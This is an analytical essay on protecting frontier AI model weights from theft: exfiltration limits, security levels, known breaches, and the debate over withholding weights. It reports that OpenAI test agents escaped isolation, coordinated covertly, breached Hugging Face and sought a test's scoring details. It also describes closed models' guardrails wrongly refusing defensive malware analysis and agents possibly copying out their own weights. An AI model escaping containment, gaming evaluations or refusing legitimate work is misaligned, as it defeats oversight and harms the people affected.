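Weights are very large and a model's answers are small, so a narrow outgoing connection can let the answers through while making the weights slow to remove. Consider a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. The files come to 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to send them is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

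- At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.
- At 10 megabits per second, it takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

A thief could copy the weights overnight at the higher speed, but would need more than two weeks at the lower one. If the thief used only a tenth of the slower connection to avoid attention, the transfer would take about six months. The limit gives the security team more time to notice the theft, but doesn't stop it if nobody is watching.

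The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Who is right may depend partly on the number of users. If a token takes about five bytes, a connection of 10 megabits per second carries 250,000 tokens a second. That is enough for 5,000 people each receiving 50 tokens a second, which would suit a research team but not a public service with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending less, for example by leaving out the model's written reasoning and sending only its final answer. They also warn that a limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave.

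Compressing the weights makes a cap on outgoing data less effective, because smaller files take less time to send. Checking whether outgoing answers match what the model should have produced can help detect a theft in progress.

A cap does not stop someone from carrying out a drive. Taking one 2-terabyte drive out of the building each day moves as much data as a constant connection of 185 megabits per second. Developers therefore also need searches, locked equipment and two-person rules. The draft standard requires transfers that exceed the cap to travel on encrypted physical media, so people will be carrying drives in and out. Encryption protects those drives only if the thief does not also have the key.

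A cap also doesn't protect the methods used to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the five levels to this kind of knowledge and lists 44 ways to steal it. Someone can learn some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A thief with the methods would still have to train a similar model, but the developer would lose part of its lead even if no weights were stolen.

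### The cost in time, money and research speed

Time may be the hardest requirement to reduce. A developer can change its password rules in a day, but it has to plan a shielded building years ahead, and chipmakers have to include security features before they finalise a design. Thiergart and colleagues want leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They hope a company that has prepared could then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

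They give no estimate in money. Nevo puts the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars, many times the $1 billion that an OC5 attacker might spend. The comparison is rough because the sum covers data centres that would also do useful computing, and Nevo does not say how much of it is for security. Under this plan the US government would own the facilities and run them in partnership with companies, which would not help a developer that wanted to keep a model from its own government.

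The effect on research is also uncertain. RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce them most. Under the draft SL5 standard, researchers would have to wait for code to pass testing before it could access the weights. Companies that spread a training run across several sites might have to stop doing so. Thiergart and colleagues say each site might train separately and exchange updates once a day on physical drives, but they call this speculative. They try to limit the delay by letting researchers work more freely in the outer network, but give no figure for how much delay would remain.

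The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that shutting down machines to contain an intrusion wastes expensive computing time, which gives a company a reason to hesitate. It also warns that monitoring tools that work in an ordinary office may not handle the amount of data in an AI data centre.

Nevo would put off many of these costs by developing the tools for SL5 now and using them only when a model's abilities require it. Research could continue at full speed in the meantime. But a developer might discover how dangerous a model is only after training it, when the weights are already on less secure machines. For that case Nevo suggests small pilot facilities that could receive the model at short notice, though moving it would not recover any copy already stolen.

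## How well are withheld weights guarded today?

Outsiders cannot inspect how the leading AI companies protect their weights. The evidence consists of known thefts and break-ins, the companies' disclosures about their defences, and estimates by people who have worked for or studied the companies.

### The record of theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. People with authorised access leaked the LLaMA and Mistral weights, so those leaks are consistent with the finding. Taken literally, the finding is wrong because NovelAI's weights were stolen, but it holds for the leading developers.

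No theft from a leading developer appears to have become public since then. In the autumn of 2026, Alper reported for Reuters that few cases of weight theft were known, while OpenAI and Anthropic had described many cases of Chinese companies training models on their models' outputs (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). A November report on Chinese models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. None of its five main findings concerns stolen weights, but it has a classified annex, so Congress may know more than it has published.

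The confirmed case closest to weight theft at a leading developer involved trade secrets. Early in 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee, a Chinese national, of stealing proprietary information about the company's AI development. According to the Justice Department's 2024 indictment, he pasted material from Google's files into a notes application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described the chips and software in Google's data centres. Two senators cited the case in a letter to AI companies, which Senator Jim Banks's office published in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). They compared stealing secrets of this kind to stealing a blueprint, and stealing weights to stealing the finished product.

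### Questions from Congress

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to find out about any undisclosed attempts to gain illegal access to their weights. He asked for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors, and for details of the measures the companies use to prevent them.

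Khanna thought that theft by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity, while theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. A company's defences might be good enough against one and not the other. Alper reported that the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and none of them appears to have published an answer since.

In April, Banks and fellow Republican senator Chuck Grassley had asked nine companies more detailed questions. They wanted to know whether each company believed it could "robustly secure model weights" from Chinese attackers, how many people had privileged access to the weights, and how that number had changed. They also asked whether the company would notify the government if it suspected a theft. The replies were due 26 May, but they do not appear to be public either.

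A full set of answers would settle much of what is now guesswork. But companies have good reason to answer privately, because a frank account of their weaknesses would help a thief. The lack of published answers is therefore weak evidence of how secure the companies are.

### Why silence is weak evidence

The public learns of a theft only if the company notices it and somebody discloses it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice the theft.

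A calculation with invented figures shows how much detection and disclosure matter. Suppose someone believes, before looking at the record, that there is a 30% chance that a thief has taken weights from a leading developer. If companies detect half of such thefts and disclose half of those they detect, the public hears about one in four. Hearing of no theft should then lower the estimate only to about 24%. If the public heard about nine thefts in ten, hearing of none would lower it to about 4%.

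The chance of hearing about a theft also depends on who the thief is. Activists who published stolen weights would reveal the theft, while an intelligence service would probably keep quiet. The lack of known thefts of leading models is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen and published one, but poor evidence that no state has secretly stolen one.

Past break-ins show failures of both detection and disclosure. The Google employee began uploading files in May 2022, according to the indictment, but Google did not detect an upload until December 2023.

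The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 (*A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*). The intruder took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

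State hackers got into Microsoft's email systems twice in 2023. In the first case, a group linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge credentials for customers' mailboxes. The group read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board found that the State Department had noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Microsoft never established how the group got the key.

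In the second case, which began that November, a Russian intelligence group tried common passwords on many accounts until it got into an old test account. The account lacked multifactor authentication, which RAND includes even in its lowest security level. The group then reached the email of Microsoft's senior executives and of its security and legal staff. Microsoft said in January 2024 that it had no evidence that the group had accessed its AI systems. In March it said the group had used information from the emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems.

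None of these intruders is known to have reached model weights. But the Russian group got into Microsoft, one of the world's largest sellers of security products, through an account that ordinary precautions would have protected. A developer may have excellent defences around its weights and still be exposed through a forgotten machine elsewhere on its network.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

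The most recent major breach began inside OpenAI, which in July 2026 was testing how well several of its models could hack. The company had reduced some of their safeguards and used controls meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible.

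METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request. METR counted about 1,200 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) that exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

**What the agents reached at Hugging Face.** Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data. The disclosure did not list private weights among the items accessed, but it does not rule out that some were exposed, because customers keep private models on the site and stolen credentials can give access to more files than an intruder is known to have read.

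Dubach adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from databases on the systems it examined. He points out that this does not rule out that data left, because the finding covers only the logs the company reviewed.

The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. This matters more for weight security than the damage at Hugging Face, because developers normally keep their unreleased models on research systems. A developer can store weights behind further barriers, so a breach of the research network does not necessarily expose them, but a thief who got as far as these models did would be closer to reaching them.

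Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to a hacking test called ExploitGym. METR later judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. In either case, they were not trying to steal weights, so the incident does not show whether they could have done so if someone had told them to.

OpenAI was slow to understand what had happened. The behaviour behind the breach had emerged in its research environment in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. After investigating, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. It learned only then that Hugging Face had already revoked them and that its own models had carried out the breach, according to Willison's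 *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

By then several days had passed since Hugging Face detected the intrusion. A thief with a fast connection can copy even a very large model in hours, so a team that takes days to recognise an intrusion needs a very strict limit on outgoing data.

OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore has to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of the earlier warning signs.

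That account suggests that OpenAI protected its research systems less well than its public service. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company plans to add network and access protections across its research systems, confine the programs that run there, test its security regularly and improve monitoring. Some of these measures are basic. OpenAI may already have had them in some form, but the plan shows that it considered its existing protections inadequate.

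Senator Banks argued in a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that existing oversight may miss models that only a company's staff can use (*Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). He asked how difficult it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful ones. Such models are especially attractive to a state because it can't get the same abilities by paying for a subscription.

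### Stolen use and stolen weights

Criminals often gain unauthorized use of a model without taking its weights. They find an unsecured server or steal a customer's API key, then use the model for their own work. Security researchers call this LLMjacking.

In the summer of 2026, Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 outside requests, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Most came from people looking for exposed models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files. One group sent its full instructions for an automated attacker, which would use the hijacked model, with the victim paying for the computing, to find targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency.

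The owner can end this kind of theft by closing the server or cancelling the key. When the model belongs to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the company's filters also still apply, which is why the group had included a jailbreak. Neither limit applies to a thief who has the weights. A report that someone has gained "access" to a restricted model therefore does not show that they have its weights.

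The decoy attracted attackers because many organisations accidentally leave model servers open. If a company runs its own private model on such a server, outsiders may be able to use the model without copying its weight files.

### Estimates of developers' security

No public audit rates the leading developers' security on RAND's five-level scale. The available estimates come from former employees, outside researchers and the companies, but none of these sources is fully reliable.

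The harshest insider account is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which compares security at American AI laboratories to that of ordinary start-ups. Aschenbrenner had worked at one of them, OpenAI, where he wrote a memo to the board after the 2023 break-in arguing that the company did too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. But OpenAI had dismissed him before he published the essay, partly because of the memo, he said, and the company disputed his description of its security. His account is also more than two years old, and the companies have spent heavily on security since.

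*AI 2027* (2025), a forecast in the form of a story by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, places a fictional leading American company at SL2 in early 2026. The company is working towards SL3, the level meant to stop major criminal groups, but is still far from protection against states. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, but the estimate rests on the judgement of a few well-informed people who did not inspect any company's systems.

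Bengio and colleagues are more cautious, writing that security varies across the industry and "may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers". Some developers say they aim to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Bengio and colleagues also cite published research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

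Among the companies, Anthropic has given one of the more specific accounts of its security. In May 2025 it said it had introduced more than 100 controls to protect the weights of its most capable model, including limits on outgoing data. It designed them mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, not the most sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. This corresponds roughly to RAND's OC3, although Anthropic does not use RAND's scale. Because Anthropic wants customers and governments to trust it, it has an incentive to overstate its security, which makes its admission that it was not prepared for a determined state more credible.

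These sources disagree about whether a leading developer can stop a major criminal group. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that a leading company would still be working towards this in early 2026, while Anthropic claimed to have largely achieved it by mid-2025. This may be partly because they were rating different things. A developer can guard its weights much more closely than the rest of its network, so a company that looks like SL2 overall might protect a few servers at SL3. In all of these estimates, no developer could reliably stop a leading state that made stealing the weights a priority.

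### How more capable AI changes attack and defence

Most of these estimates predate the models of 2026, which are much better at hacking. In previous attacks, people used AI to write code or phishing emails, or to automate single tasks. Hugging Face said that an autonomous system carried out an entire intrusion into its systems in July (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests.

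RAND classifies attackers largely by how many skilled people they can call on. If software can supply some of that skill, a small group can attempt what used to require a large one. Symantec's researchers said the attacker they caught used only known techniques, but that combining them in one automated system lowered the skill needed for a broad campaign. A developer that was safe from moderately skilled hackers in 2024 may face the same people with much better tools.

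The evidence for this is still limited. OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model with reduced safeguards and ran at a scale few criminals could pay for. The group Symantec observed was looking for servers with no protection. Neither case shows that AI can defeat defences built specifically for weights.

AI also helps defenders. Hugging Face used it to detect and investigate the July intrusion. The company first tried leading closed models, but their guardrails blocked the analysis of malicious code, so it turned to GLM, whose weights are public. CBS News reports that Claude Opus and Fable had misclassified the work as an attempted attack. Developers of closed models can avoid this problem by using their own models without the guardrails. Bengio and colleagues describe a Google system, Big Sleep, that looks for unknown software flaws and reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one in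 2025. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall.

A leading developer gets its best model before any attacker does, and can use it to search its own code for flaws and repair them. This advantage lasts only while the weights are secure, because a thief who stole a strong hacking model could use it without safeguards to attack the next developer.

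The same models also create a new insider risk. Reducing the number of employees with access to the weights would achieve less if hundreds of AI agents could reach the same machines, especially agents that have already found flaws in shared systems. Grassley and Banks asked companies what they would do if one of their own models tried to copy its weights out. Requiring two people to approve a transfer also helps against this risk, provided an agent cannot supply either approval.

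This concern led OpenAI to change its own practice in August 2026. It said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework. Reuters reported on 7 August, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. The pause shows that a developer will accept some delay for security. It also means that some work on Astra had taken place under controls OpenAI no longer considered sufficient. The weights already existed by then, and tighter controls could not undo any earlier theft.

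### Which attackers can developers stop?

The leading developers can probably protect their weights from amateurs (OC1) and from professional hackers who make only a moderate effort (OC2). If these attackers had been stealing weights, some would probably have published them or tried to sell them, and no leading model's weights have appeared that way. Protection is less certain at companies that have said nothing about their security, and AI tools may be making these attackers more dangerous.

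Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees (OC3) are harder to stop. A developer with strict controls around its weights can plausibly stop most of them. Anthropic says it built its defences for this purpose, but no independent test has publicly confirmed the claim. Some leading companies may not have reached this level, since OpenAI's research systems failed in July to contain agents that the company was supposed to be watching. Insiders are a particular worry, because a Google employee took secrets for months before anyone noticed.

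Developers probably can't rely on keeping out a leading intelligence service that runs a serious operation against them (OC4). Anthropic did not claim it could, and state hackers have broken into Microsoft, which has far more experience defending itself than any AI start-up. A given attempt might still fail, or the service might decide that the weights are not worth the effort. No developer is known to have the protection that RAND describes against a state's highest-priority operations (OC5).

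The judgement about states is firmer than the one about criminals, because insiders, outside researchers and at least one developer agree on it. Nobody outside government can say whether a state has already stolen withheld weights, because the public record would look much the same if one had.

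## If a state can steal the weights, does withholding achieve anything?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case that withholding weights achieves nothing. In a July 2024 essay, he answered people who wanted American companies to close their models to keep them from China. He wrote that closing the models "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies". Pablo Chavez, a former vice president at Google Cloud, quoted this central passage in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

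### Zuckerberg's argument and Meta's interest

Zuckerberg argued that America's rivals are very good at espionage and that most technology companies are far from able to stop them. If all leading models were closed, he reasoned, a few large companies and America's adversaries would have them, but allies and smaller organisations would not. He preferred an open ecosystem, in which American companies would work closely with their government and stay ahead by moving faster.

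The argument needs five premises:

1. A rival state can steal the weights of a leading American model.
2. It will choose to do so.
3. It has the computers and skill to use them.
4. Keeping the weights private deprives allies and smaller organisations of the model.
5. Keeping the model from anyone other than that state matters little.

If all five are true, withholding has a cost and almost no benefit.

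Zuckerberg did not repeat the espionage argument when he set out his views at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. He now bases his case for openness on the balance of power, and thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He also argues that competitors copy innovations within months, so that even a two-month lead is valuable. Neither argument depends on theft. He also wants developers to send checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved partway through training, to the government. This would give thieves another target, but he does not discuss how officials would guard them.

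Meta has a commercial interest in openness. Chavez points out that the company mainly uses AI in its own products, so it benefits if no supplier of models becomes powerful enough to threaten its advertising business. The technology newsletter Platformer wrote that the proposals in the 2026 essay "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests". For example, Zuckerberg wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, and those controls help Meta's open models compete with Chinese ones.

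Meta also withholds some of its weights. Zuckerberg wrote in a July 2025 letter that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (MacDailyNews, *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, 2025). In August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer but kept the paid model Muse Spark closed, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026). Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta also planned to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2.

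Meta may have kept Muse Spark closed simply to make money, which it could do even if China had a copy. But withholding a model for safety makes sense only if doing so can keep it from somebody.

### Could a state take the weights and use them?

Developers probably cannot rely on keeping out a leading intelligence service. RAND's Sella Nevo described what such a service can do in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. In an operation that began in 2019 and went unnoticed for about 14 months, a group that investigators link to Russian foreign intelligence broke into SolarWinds, whose software manages other organisations' networks. The group hid a backdoor in the company's software updates, which about 18,000 organisations installed. It then chose more than 200 of them to attack further, including Microsoft, the US Treasury and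 the Pentagon.

States can also find software flaws in ways that criminals can't. According to Nevo, China requires any researcher or organisation with a presence in the country to report flaws to the government, which passes them to its own hackers.

Even so, Nevo warns against fatalism. Better security increases the resources an attack needs, so fewer organisations can attempt it and those that do are less likely to succeed. A state that can steal weights may still fail to get a particular model, or may get it a year late.

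Whether a state would try to steal the weights depends on the model. Banerjee notes that developers would probably tighten security after a theft, so a state might get only one chance, though he would not be surprised if it got many. If chances are few, a state should save them for a model it badly wants, such as an unreleased one that speeds up AI research enough for a lagging country to overtake its rivals.

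A state has little reason to steal a closed model that is weaker than one it can download. The US Commerce Department used this reasoning to exempt such models from an export licensing rule, according to *The open weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong. This holds for general ability, but a model that is weaker overall could still be the best at one dangerous task.

The model a state most wants may also differ from the one most useful to terrorists. A state with its own weapons scientists would gain little from a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, while a terrorist group could gain a great deal. If the model were good at nothing else, the state might not bother to steal it. But leading models are general-purpose, so a model that could help a beginner make a pathogen may also be good at finding software flaws, an ability a state would want.

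A state that stole the weights would still need chips to run them. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, the weights alone fill the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A major state can find 25 chips despite export controls. Nevo considers the other requirements for running the model, such as some knowledge of machine learning, small compared with those for training it. But running 10,000 copies, perhaps to automate research, would take about 250,000 chips. Export controls therefore do little to stop a small team from using stolen weights to design a weapon, but they can limit how much the weights help a state's economy or research.

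In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg credits export controls with slowing foreign laboratories. He also expects defenders to get more out of the same models than attackers because defenders will have more computing power. If he is right, a state that steals an American model will still get less out of it than the United States does.

The thief would also have to work out how to build the next model. Banerjee thinks that weights reveal little about this beyond the model's architecture, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents, which the thief could then question it about. Nevo thinks a theft could still put a state years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He adds that it does not matter to someone planning a catastrophic attack that the developer will have a better model a few months later.

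The premises about theft and use are therefore plausible when a leading state wants a leading model. They are much less plausible for states with few chips or little expertise, and for models that are no more useful to a state than those it can already download.

### Do allies and smaller organisations go without?

A developer can withhold a model's weights and still let people use the model as a hosted service. A university in an allied country could use the hosted model, but it couldn't alter it freely, run it on private machines or keep using it if the developer withdrew it. It may also pay more. The companies that support open weights argue in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* that start-ups and public institutions benefit from being able to build on advanced models without paying the highest prices for every task.

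These are real drawbacks, but going without the model would be worse. Zuckerberg's description fits best when a developer keeps a model entirely internal. If a state then steals the model, it gains a capability that the developer's own allies lack.

This could matter a great deal for hacking. The thief could use a stolen model to look for flaws in other countries' systems, while the people defending those systems had only weaker models, or hosted ones whose filters blocked their work. Hugging Face ran into such filters on closed models in July 2026. But a developer can help trusted defenders find and repair flaws by giving them hosted access with fewer restrictions, without releasing the weights to everyone. Publishing the weights would make the model available to more defenders, particularly small organisations that no developer has vetted, but also to more attackers.

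### Why a thief would keep the copy

The weakest premise is that it matters little whether anyone else gets the model. Developers may fear terrorists, criminals and reckless individuals as much as any state. Nevo mentions ChaosGPT, an agent built on GPT-4 and given the goal of destroying humanity, which someone released within a month of GPT-4's launch. It achieved very little because models then were poor at planning, but its release suggests that someone will try to misuse a capable model soon after it becomes available.

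The objection to Zuckerberg's argument is that withholding can still keep the weights from everyone else, because a state that steals them has good reasons to keep its copy secret. Publishing the weights would damage its diplomatic relations and let other countries download the same files, so it would lose its advantage over them. The developer might also learn of the theft, then find and close the route the thieves had used. And if the model could help terrorists make a pathogen, publishing it would put the state's own population at risk.

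This protection doesn't require the state to be responsible or to care about anyone else's safety, only to protect its own advantage.

Zuckerberg has a separate answer to the danger from small groups. Chavez notes that Zuckerberg stressed in his 2024 essay that large institutions have much more computing power, so they can use AI on a greater scale than smaller players. In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg argues more generally that society is safe as long as defenders have more power and resources than the people they are trying to stop. He gives the example of a very powerful hacking system. One person with sole access could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, they would use it to secure their systems.

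This argument is most persuasive for hacking, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it and send the fix to everyone. But many organisations are slow to install fixes, so attackers with the same model have time to use the flaw. The argument is less persuasive for biology. A defender with more computing power might design a vaccine sooner, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it while the disease spread.

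Zuckerberg's 2026 essay acknowledges some of this difference. He wants governments to control dangerous physical materials and approve new treatments faster. He also observes that people have long been able to make harmful compounds and have rarely caused major harm with them, and says that if harmful cases begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". But a developer could not take back weights it had already published.

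### How a secret copy could still spread

A state could keep the stolen files secret and still help spread what the model can do. Its intelligence service might give them to a domestic AI developer, which could train its own model on the stolen model's answers and publish the result. The new model's weights would differ from the stolen ones, so comparing files would not expose the theft. A secret passphrase that the original developer had trained into its model might not carry over either.

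Chinese companies have allegedly copied the capabilities of American models without stealing their weights. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, accused six companies of distilling American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Хакер's *Anthropic и власти США обвиняют китайские компании в дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese authorities probably knew. Several of the accused companies publish weights.

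One of them, Moonshot AI, shows how little a diplomatic threat may achieve. In July a White House official publicly accused the company of covertly distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Moonshot had announced that it would publish the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July, and CBS News later described it as open-weight. Banerjee's argument that diplomatic consequences would deter a state from publishing a stolen model may therefore not apply to models that the state's companies derive from a stolen one.

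Still, an intelligence service might not want to share the weights with a commercial developer. More people would know about the theft, and a sudden improvement in the developer's models would attract suspicion. A derived model may also lack the ability that made the original dangerous, since the company decides what to train it on. This route seems most likely in a country where the state and its AI companies cooperate closely and the companies already publish their best models.

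The stolen copy could also leak. A state that steals weights has to guard them against its own employees and against other states. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can copy the weights, as it did for Meta when it distributed LLaMA. In an example Nevo gives for AI companies, 50 people can copy the weights and each has a 2% chance of leaking them, so the chance of a leak is about 64%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it falls to about 5%.

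An intelligence service can probably get closer to the better figure than a company can, because it vets its staff more thoroughly and can keep the files on an isolated network. But intelligence services lose files too. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA, which had every reason to keep them secret. Within weeks, attackers used one of the tools in WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world.

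The risk grows as a state uses the model more widely. A state that runs it for one secret project can keep the files in a single building, but a state that wants its army, police and laboratories to use it may have to make many more copies. It could reduce the risk by hosting the model centrally, as a company does.

If a state that stole the weights sold them, more parties would hold them, each with its own security problems. Banerjee assumes that only countries competing to build advanced AI would want to buy the weights, and those countries would have reason to keep them secret. A poor or isolated state might be less selective about its buyers. The objection that a thief would keep the weights to itself is therefore stronger for a rich state with its own AI industry than for a state that mainly wants money.

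None of these routes is certain, and all of them take time. If a stolen model becomes public two years after the theft, withholding has still kept it from terrorists for those two years, unless someone else has published an equally capable model in the meantime.

### When the state is the threat

A state that steals the weights could itself use the model to attack power grids, watch its own citizens, develop weapons or speed up its military research. Even if the state kept its copy secret, that would not prevent these harms, and it may make them worse because the victims won't know what they are facing.

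For these harms Zuckerberg is largely right, although the delay before the theft may still have helped. If the state took a year to steal the model, defenders had a year to repair the flaws that the model could find.

Publishing a model can still do harm after a state has stolen it. Suppose one state has stolen a model that is very good at finding flaws in industrial equipment. If the developer then publishes the weights, defenders everywhere gain a tool, but so do criminal groups and every other hostile state. Publishing helps only if defenders gain more from the weights than all the new attackers do and more than they would from hosted access, and the theft alone doesn't show that either is true.

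A developer also might not know whether a state has stolen its weights. If it published every model that a state could have stolen, it would release some that no state had taken.

### Altman's case for better security

In the same week as Zuckerberg's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in the Washington Post that the United States should keep its lead by protecting its technology. He described a choice between AI that a US-led coalition develops and shares, and AI that authoritarian governments use to strengthen their power. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, lists his four proposals: robust security measures to preserve the coalition's lead, more data centres and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment, and international norms for AI. Altman also wrote that some chips, training data and code might be too sensitive to leave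 the United States, in a passage that Chavez quotes.

Chavez sees a disagreement about espionage behind the dispute between Altman and Zuckerberg. Altman thinks the United States and its allies can still protect their AI systems from Chinese intruders. Zuckerberg assumes the intruders are already inside, so he thinks the best response is to keep advancing to stay ahead of them.

Both were arguing mainly about rival states. Altman wanted security to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and theft by one of them would defeat that purpose. His argument therefore depends on defences that can stop a leading intelligence service, which no developer is known to have. He was calling for companies and governments to build these defences, so their absence does not refute him. But until they exist, withholding weights cannot reliably achieve his aim.

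OpenAI's commercial interest is as clear as Meta's. The company sells access to its models, so it has to protect them to become profitable, as Chavez notes. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* reports that Altman also wanted more security and funding for data centres, which would help OpenAI if public money paid for them. He has since moved closer to supporting open weights, and OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights in 2025. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes him as trying to "occupy both sides of the divide".

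Each chief executive's estimate of what security can achieve supports his own company's business, so neither estimate is good evidence. RAND, which sells no models, took a middle position, that companies might be able to stop a state but probably only with government help.

### Guarding weights against terrorists but not superpowers

One can agree with Zuckerberg about espionage and still want to withhold weights, as the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, do in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call security that could stop a superpower "implausible". They would protect weights against well-resourced terrorist groups and against insiders who might release a model for ideological reasons, for instance because they believe technology should be open or AIs should be free.

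They think that trying to keep out the most capable states would take years and damage the country that attempted it. They write that at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these people would send their talent abroad, and the companies would have to move everyone else to isolated sites.

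"Superintelligence Strategy" also warns that extreme secrecy could provoke an attack. Its wider proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Some spying is useful under this arrangement, because a state that can see what its rival is building has less reason to attack out of fear.

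Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang find theft by a superpower concerning, but think that publishing weights capable of helping to make weapons of mass destruction "may pose a far greater threat". They consider terrorists far more likely than states to create biological weapons, so they propose an international agreement not to publish any model as capable as an expert virologist. For companies, they recommend multifactor authentication, programmes to detect insider threats, and limiting access to the weights to people who need it. A company could also announce, truthfully or as a bluff, that it had hidden backdoors in its weights, to make a thief afraid to use them.

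The comparison with nuclear weapons also applies to the risk that a stolen copy will leak. The United States wanted Russia to keep track of its nuclear material because neither country would gain if terrorists got it, and after the Soviet Union collapsed, an American programme helped to secure that material. A rival that had stolen dangerous weights would have a similar interest in guarding them, but the two sides would find it hard to cooperate on securing a copy that the thief denied having.

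The position relies on deterrence to control what a rival superpower does with a stolen model, but nobody has tested whether states would carry out their threats or stop at limited sabotage. It may also be too pessimistic about security. RAND's 2026 design for a highly secure data centre and the draft SL5 standard suggest that developers could protect a few important models from states without isolating the whole company, though neither has been tried yet.

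### Where the argument succeeds

Whether theft by a state makes withholding pointless depends on what the developer wanted to prevent and on whether the weights then become public.

| Reason for withholding | If a state steals the weights and keeps them secret | If the weights, or an equally capable derived model, become public |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing terrorists from making a pathogen | Still works | Fails |
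| Preventing criminals from using the model to hack | Still works | Fails |
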